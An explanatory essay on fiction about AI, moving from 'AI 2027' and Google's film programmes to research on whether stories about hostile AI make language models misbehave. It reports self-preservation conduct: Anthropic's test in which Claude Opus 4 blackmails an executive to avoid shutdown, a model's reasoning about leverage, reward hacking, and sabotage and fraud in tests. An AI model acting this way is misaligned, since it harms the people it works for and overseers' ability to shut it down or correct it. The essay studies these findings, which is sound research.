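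"AI 2027" includes its assumptions and calculations, so readers can dispute a growth rate instead of a plot. It also gives dates, so it can turn out wrong in a way that *The Terminator* can't. But a story has to pick one date. The authors said they thought the most dramatic events would probably come somewhat later than in the scenario, but people remember the year in the title.

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. As with Biden, this is evidence of exposure, but there seems to be no account like Kaplan's of Vance asking a question afterwards, or of the government acting on the answer.

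### How much attention does a dollar buy?

The scenario reached many more people as a video. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, turned it into a YouTube film that drew millions of views. Other channels, such as Rational Animations and Robert Miles's, have explained AI risk for years with cartoons, thought experiments or a presenter speaking to camera.

In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated how cost-effective such channels are. They adjusted the minutes people spent watching for the quality of the audience and the message, then divided by the cost. A channel that spends $10,000 and gets a million minutes of viewing has 100 minutes per dollar before adjustment. If the raters judge its audience half as valuable as another channel's, its score drops to 50 for the same viewing time.

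Abramovitch and Chen based those ratings on their own judgement, and Chen helps run Manifund, which raises money for projects of this kind. He therefore has a reason to want the comparison to be useful, and perhaps to want it to make video in general look good. Their method is sensible for comparing channels, but it doesn't measure how many viewers changed their minds, since a sceptic who watches a whole video to mock it counts the same as someone who is convinced.

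Small productions have even less evidence of their effect on audiences. *Seat at the Table* is a short fiction film for people who know little about AI. A girl called Eva visits her father's company and meets Liam, its most advanced system, whom she imagines as a polite and clever child. The company's co-founder thinks Liam is too dangerous to release. In a post announcing the film, its maker says the effect on its intended viewers is "always hard to gauge" and asks people to show it to friends and report back.

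The maker deserves credit for asking, but the answers will be too favourable. Most of the people who report back will have liked the film, and their friends will have watched it with someone who hoped they would be impressed. It would cost very little to send the link to 200 strangers with a question they could answer only if they had understood why Liam might be dangerous.

### Google pays for friendlier films

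AI companies have more money than campaigners and object to fiction for different reasons. In April 2025 Google announced AI on Screen, a programme with the talent and production company Range Media Partners. They planned to commission short films about people's relationship with AI over 18 months and perhaps turn some into features. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* asks for stories about "emotional and ethical dilemmas" and describes films as a chance to show "the ways we want to coexist with this technology."

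Mira Lane, the Google vice president in charge, was blunter. She wrote on her LinkedIn profile that she was helping the company to "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google is getting into the filmmaking business* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn't ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) describes AI as having a "massive public relations problem" and notes that Google has a large stake in changing how people see it. These films are not made with AI, but Google has a separate deal with the director Darren Aronofsky, whose studio uses Google's video tools to make films on other subjects.

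The first AI on Screen film was *Sweetwater*, written by Sean Douglas and directed by his father, Michael Keaton, who also stars in it. A man visits his childhood home and finds an AI-powered hologram of his late mother, who was a celebrity. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* says the meeting forces him to face his grief. The second film, *Lucid*, is about a couple who risk everything on a device for sharing dreams.

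Schwartz, in *Google's AI Oscar-Bait*, called *Sweetwater* "AI agitprop" and was pleased that Academy voters had preferred new filmmakers. "Agitprop" seems too strong for a film about a man upset by a hologram. If Google had wanted a simple advertisement, it could have shown the hologram doing something useful for him.

The choice of subject is a better reason for suspicion. An AI copy of a dead parent raises a real ethical question, but a private one. Nobody in such a story loses a job or gets a call from a cloned voice, and no company releases a product too early to beat a rival. Google could fund many honest and moving films about grief without funding one about Google. It did ask for thrillers in its announcement, though, and if one of the commissioned films blames an AI developer, the critics will have been too cynical.

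Viewers can also easily miss that a technology company paid for a film, and then they can't take that into account when they judge it. 100 Zeros, another Google venture with Range, helped to make the horror film *Cuckoo* (2024), but its name appeared only in the credits because it sought no publicity for its role, according to SiliconANGLE. A company can also drop a film it already has to influence what people see, as many in Hollywood suspected when Amazon dropped *Artificial*.

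None of this will necessarily make people like AI more. *Robot and Frank* gave students a clearer idea of care robots, but it is uncertain whether the film made them keener to use one. A short film about a hologram might similarly teach people that such holograms are possible, but some will find the idea horrible.

Google has since taken a more direct approach by supporting the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for short films and trailers that took entries until 15 August 2026. Google asked for visions of "an optimistic, technology-forward future" and will help the winner turn a three-minute entry into a full-length film. Entrants could use any method, including Google's AI video tool, Flow. AI on Screen invited filmmakers to explore dilemmas, but a story in which the technology goes wrong and stays wrong probably doesn't fit what this contest asked for.

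## Can stories about hostile AI affect the AI systems trained on them?

The entrants in Google's contest are making films for people. Other writers have begun to produce stories for language models to train on, because some safety researchers suspect that fiction about hostile AI makes real AI systems behave worse. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in an essay of March 2025. The hypothesis has four steps:

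1. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. To predict a story about a computer that someone is about to switch off, it has to learn what such computers usually do in stories.
2. In post-training, developers teach the model to play a helpful assistant and tell it that it is an AI.
3. Post-training can't cover every situation. In an unfamiliar one, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.
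4. Many of the AIs in that text lie to people or fight to stay switched on, so the model does too.

If stories about hostile AI affect the models trained on them, a model should behave better when developers remove text about AI from its training data or add stories about well-behaved AI, and worse when they add stories about hostile AI. The model could act like a hostile AI without any wish to survive, just as an actor can play a murderer without wanting anybody dead.

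Nonfiction can also affect models. In 2023 journalists and bloggers wrote a lot about Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. According to *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), those accounts ended up in the training data of later models, which can now imitate Sydney.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

The best-known example is the blackmail simulation that Hou and colleagues included in their Doomsday packet. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at an invented company, Summit Bridge. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* (2026), the emails revealed that the company was about to take the model offline and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences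 of its actions for its goals. Claude used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). That could include news, essays and forum posts as well as fiction. In a longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI to behave in one. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), leaves out the "most likely".

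Kutasov and colleagues had also considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether habits from other parts of the training had carried over. They decided that the main problem was a gap in safety training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools such as email. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the hypothesis, because safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves rather than how AIs in general do. But the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

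The researchers then added different material to the training of several models. Some of it was fiction, written by a model, about AIs that follow Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail.

| Material added | Change in bad behaviour in tests |
|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | From 22% to 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | From 22% to about 3% |
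| Chats in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | From 22% to near zero |
| Documents about the constitution, together with stories | Blackmail from 65% to 19% |
| About 12,000 stories, on top of other documents | Rates lower by a factor of 1.3 to 3 |

The last row is the best evidence about fiction, because the comparison models had the other documents but not these stories. It suggests that good stories can improve a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail, since nobody tested Claude with those stories removed from its training. Training can also improve behaviour without reversing whatever caused the problem. The advice chats worked very well too, even though no AI in them is in danger.

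Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, reports that the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. Silicon Canals (2026) points out that, according to the footnote, Sonnet 4.5 still did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and later models may have been pretrained on text about the test. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test. In October the site also corrected its earlier article, which had treated science fiction as the proven cause.

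### Training models with and without text about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four small language models from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) plus a shorter final stage. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent machines such as HAL, about 9 percent of the material. The third got ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents in which AIs behaved badly when a lot was at stake. The fourth got the same mix, except that the AIs behaved well.

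The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it thousands of questions, each a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The questions came in two sets, and the added documents covered the situations in only the first.

| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
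|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results on the first set of questions matched all three predictions. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked in situations that the added documents hadn't covered. After post-training, when the researchers told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples still chose badly less often than the ordinary one, 9 percent of the time compared with 34 percent.

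The evidence that hostile text does harm is weaker. Choosing badly 51 percent of the time is about what a model would do by picking at random, and the extra hostile text made no difference on the second set. After post-training, the model trained on that text behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. But hostile text added late in training left a lasting increase in bad choices.

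The filter removed news and research as well as novels, so this comparison can't show what fiction contributed. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They were far too weak to run a company's email, so Tice and colleagues could measure only which action a model picked from a list. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once because of the cost.

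### Stories without any AI in them

Stories without robots might still influence AI systems. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on 6,000 very short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after someone insults him. Afterwards, the model never gave harmful advice to polite users, but it did so in 16 percent of conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.9 percent for a model trained only on harmless stories.

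The models picked up habits mostly from characters who resembled them. When helpful and dismissive characters were given different odd habits, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows, a model copied the helpful characters in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive ones in about 10 percent. If this applies to famous films, HAL may be a worse influence than Skynet, because he is a polite assistant for most of *2001*. This is only a guess, because the researchers used thousands of similar stories with hardly any plot, while a model's usual training data mixes *2001* with billions of unrelated pages.

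Later training can also undo what a model learns from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 190 million tokens about an AI that assigns trading ships according to a fair-minded charter instead of picking the cheapest. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model chose the charter 90 percent of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 percent, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

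By the same reasoning, a modest amount of good post-training might undo the effect of decades of stories about killer robots. Both effects mean that a model's behavior depends mostly on the later stages of training, which developers fully control.

### Rewards, reasoning and thrillers

A model could threaten an executive even if it hadn't learned to do so from science fiction. In an excerpt that Kutasov and colleagues published, a model with the goal of serving American interests writes that it couldn't do so after being shut down, and that the executive's affair gives it leverage. This is instrumental convergence, which should apply even to a system that had never been trained on stories about AI. However, the model's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of its behavior, and it could have learned the argument from people who write about AI risk.

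The scenario also contains a secret affair and a deadline, which any thriller reader could recognize as a setup for blackmail. A model might therefore have learned to blackmail from stories about human villains.

Rewards in training are another possible cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that broader misbehaviour can grow out of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked more independently on tasks. The researchers removed the broader misbehaviour with documents that broke the association between such cheating and being bad. In that case, rewards started the misbehaviour, but ideas the model had absorbed from text helped it spread.

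Models have also behaved badly in tests in ways other than blackmail. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers did things such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Helping a person commit fraud bears little resemblance to what Skynet does.

To separate these causes, researchers could train two capable models on the same text, except with fiction about AI removed for one of them, and give both the blackmail test. They could also replace the AI in the test with a human employee who is about to lose his job and ask the model to continue the story. If the employee resorts to blackmail as often as the AI does, stories about AI are probably not the main cause.

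### Are novelists to blame?

According to Future of Being Human, Maynard began his count of AI films in response to Anthropic's claim. The count is a fair reply to anyone who says that all AI fiction is bleak, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because models learn mainly from text, and people have written far more about *The Terminator* than about most of the gentler films he counted. A more useful count would cover only stories in which an AI learns that someone plans to switch it off, and record what the AI does next.

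Others objected that Anthropic was shifting the blame. In *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, Thubron (2026) summed up the company's explanation as "so it's our fault". Elon Musk asked whether it was Yudkowsky's fault, then added, "Maybe me too."

Anthropic benefits from an explanation that traces the problem to other people's writing, but in the same explanation it admits that its own post-training failed to correct the problem. The company also chose what to train on and decided when the model was ready to release. Novelists wrote for human readers, in most cases long before anyone trained a chatbot on their books. Even if their stories turn out to be part of the cause, the developer was responsible for finding out what the model had learned from them.

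### Fiction written for models

Scott Siskind, a blogger who works with the group behind *AI 2027*, once helped to write a post doubting that talking about dangerous AI brings it about. The post ended by suggesting that, if it did, someone could solve the problem by writing a few thousand books about AI behaving well. Siskind thought he was joking, according to a later post of his quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025). His grants programme then gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about 5,000 such novels.

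Silverbook used AI to write the stories. In *Silicon Morality Plays* he describes a second set, about angelic beings who love humanity. Researchers could then tell a model that it was one of these beings, though he didn't really expect this to work. Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of story on their small models, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories did much worse than the short, dense documents in their main experiment. The researchers suggest this is because most of the text in a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, though the dense documents also resembled the test questions more closely.

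In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook called the results for the angelic beings mildly positive but said he had become more pessimistic that fiction could efficiently give an AI a character. He proposed trying something closer to CocoMelon, a very repetitive cartoon for toddlers. Anthropic had better results with stories, perhaps because its models were more capable or because its stories explained the characters' reasons.

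Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares the present situation to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history and hardly any good ones. This is a reasonable argument for adding better stories, but better stories can still have villains, as many children's books do. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI often had the AI consider a harmful action and then reject it. A useful story for a model can therefore include temptation, which might also make the story less formulaic and dull, a complaint raised in *Machining Friction* about fiction written for this purpose.

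Some campaigners already hope to influence AI models on behalf of other causes. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* offers $5,000 in prizes for documents in which AIs protect animals and other non-human beings, and its organisers plan to offer the collection to AI companies. A company that accepts such a collection will have to decide whose idea of good behaviour its models should learn.

Writers don't need to make their fictional machines nicer because of these findings. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, roughly one four-millionth of the text each of Tice and colleagues' models was trained on. The documents the researchers added were about as long as 38,000 such novels. Many authors together might have an effect, but a developer can outweigh them by adding its own text to the training data, without asking anyone to withdraw a book. An author who dropped a warning about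 AI to avoid influencing models would also keep it from human readers.
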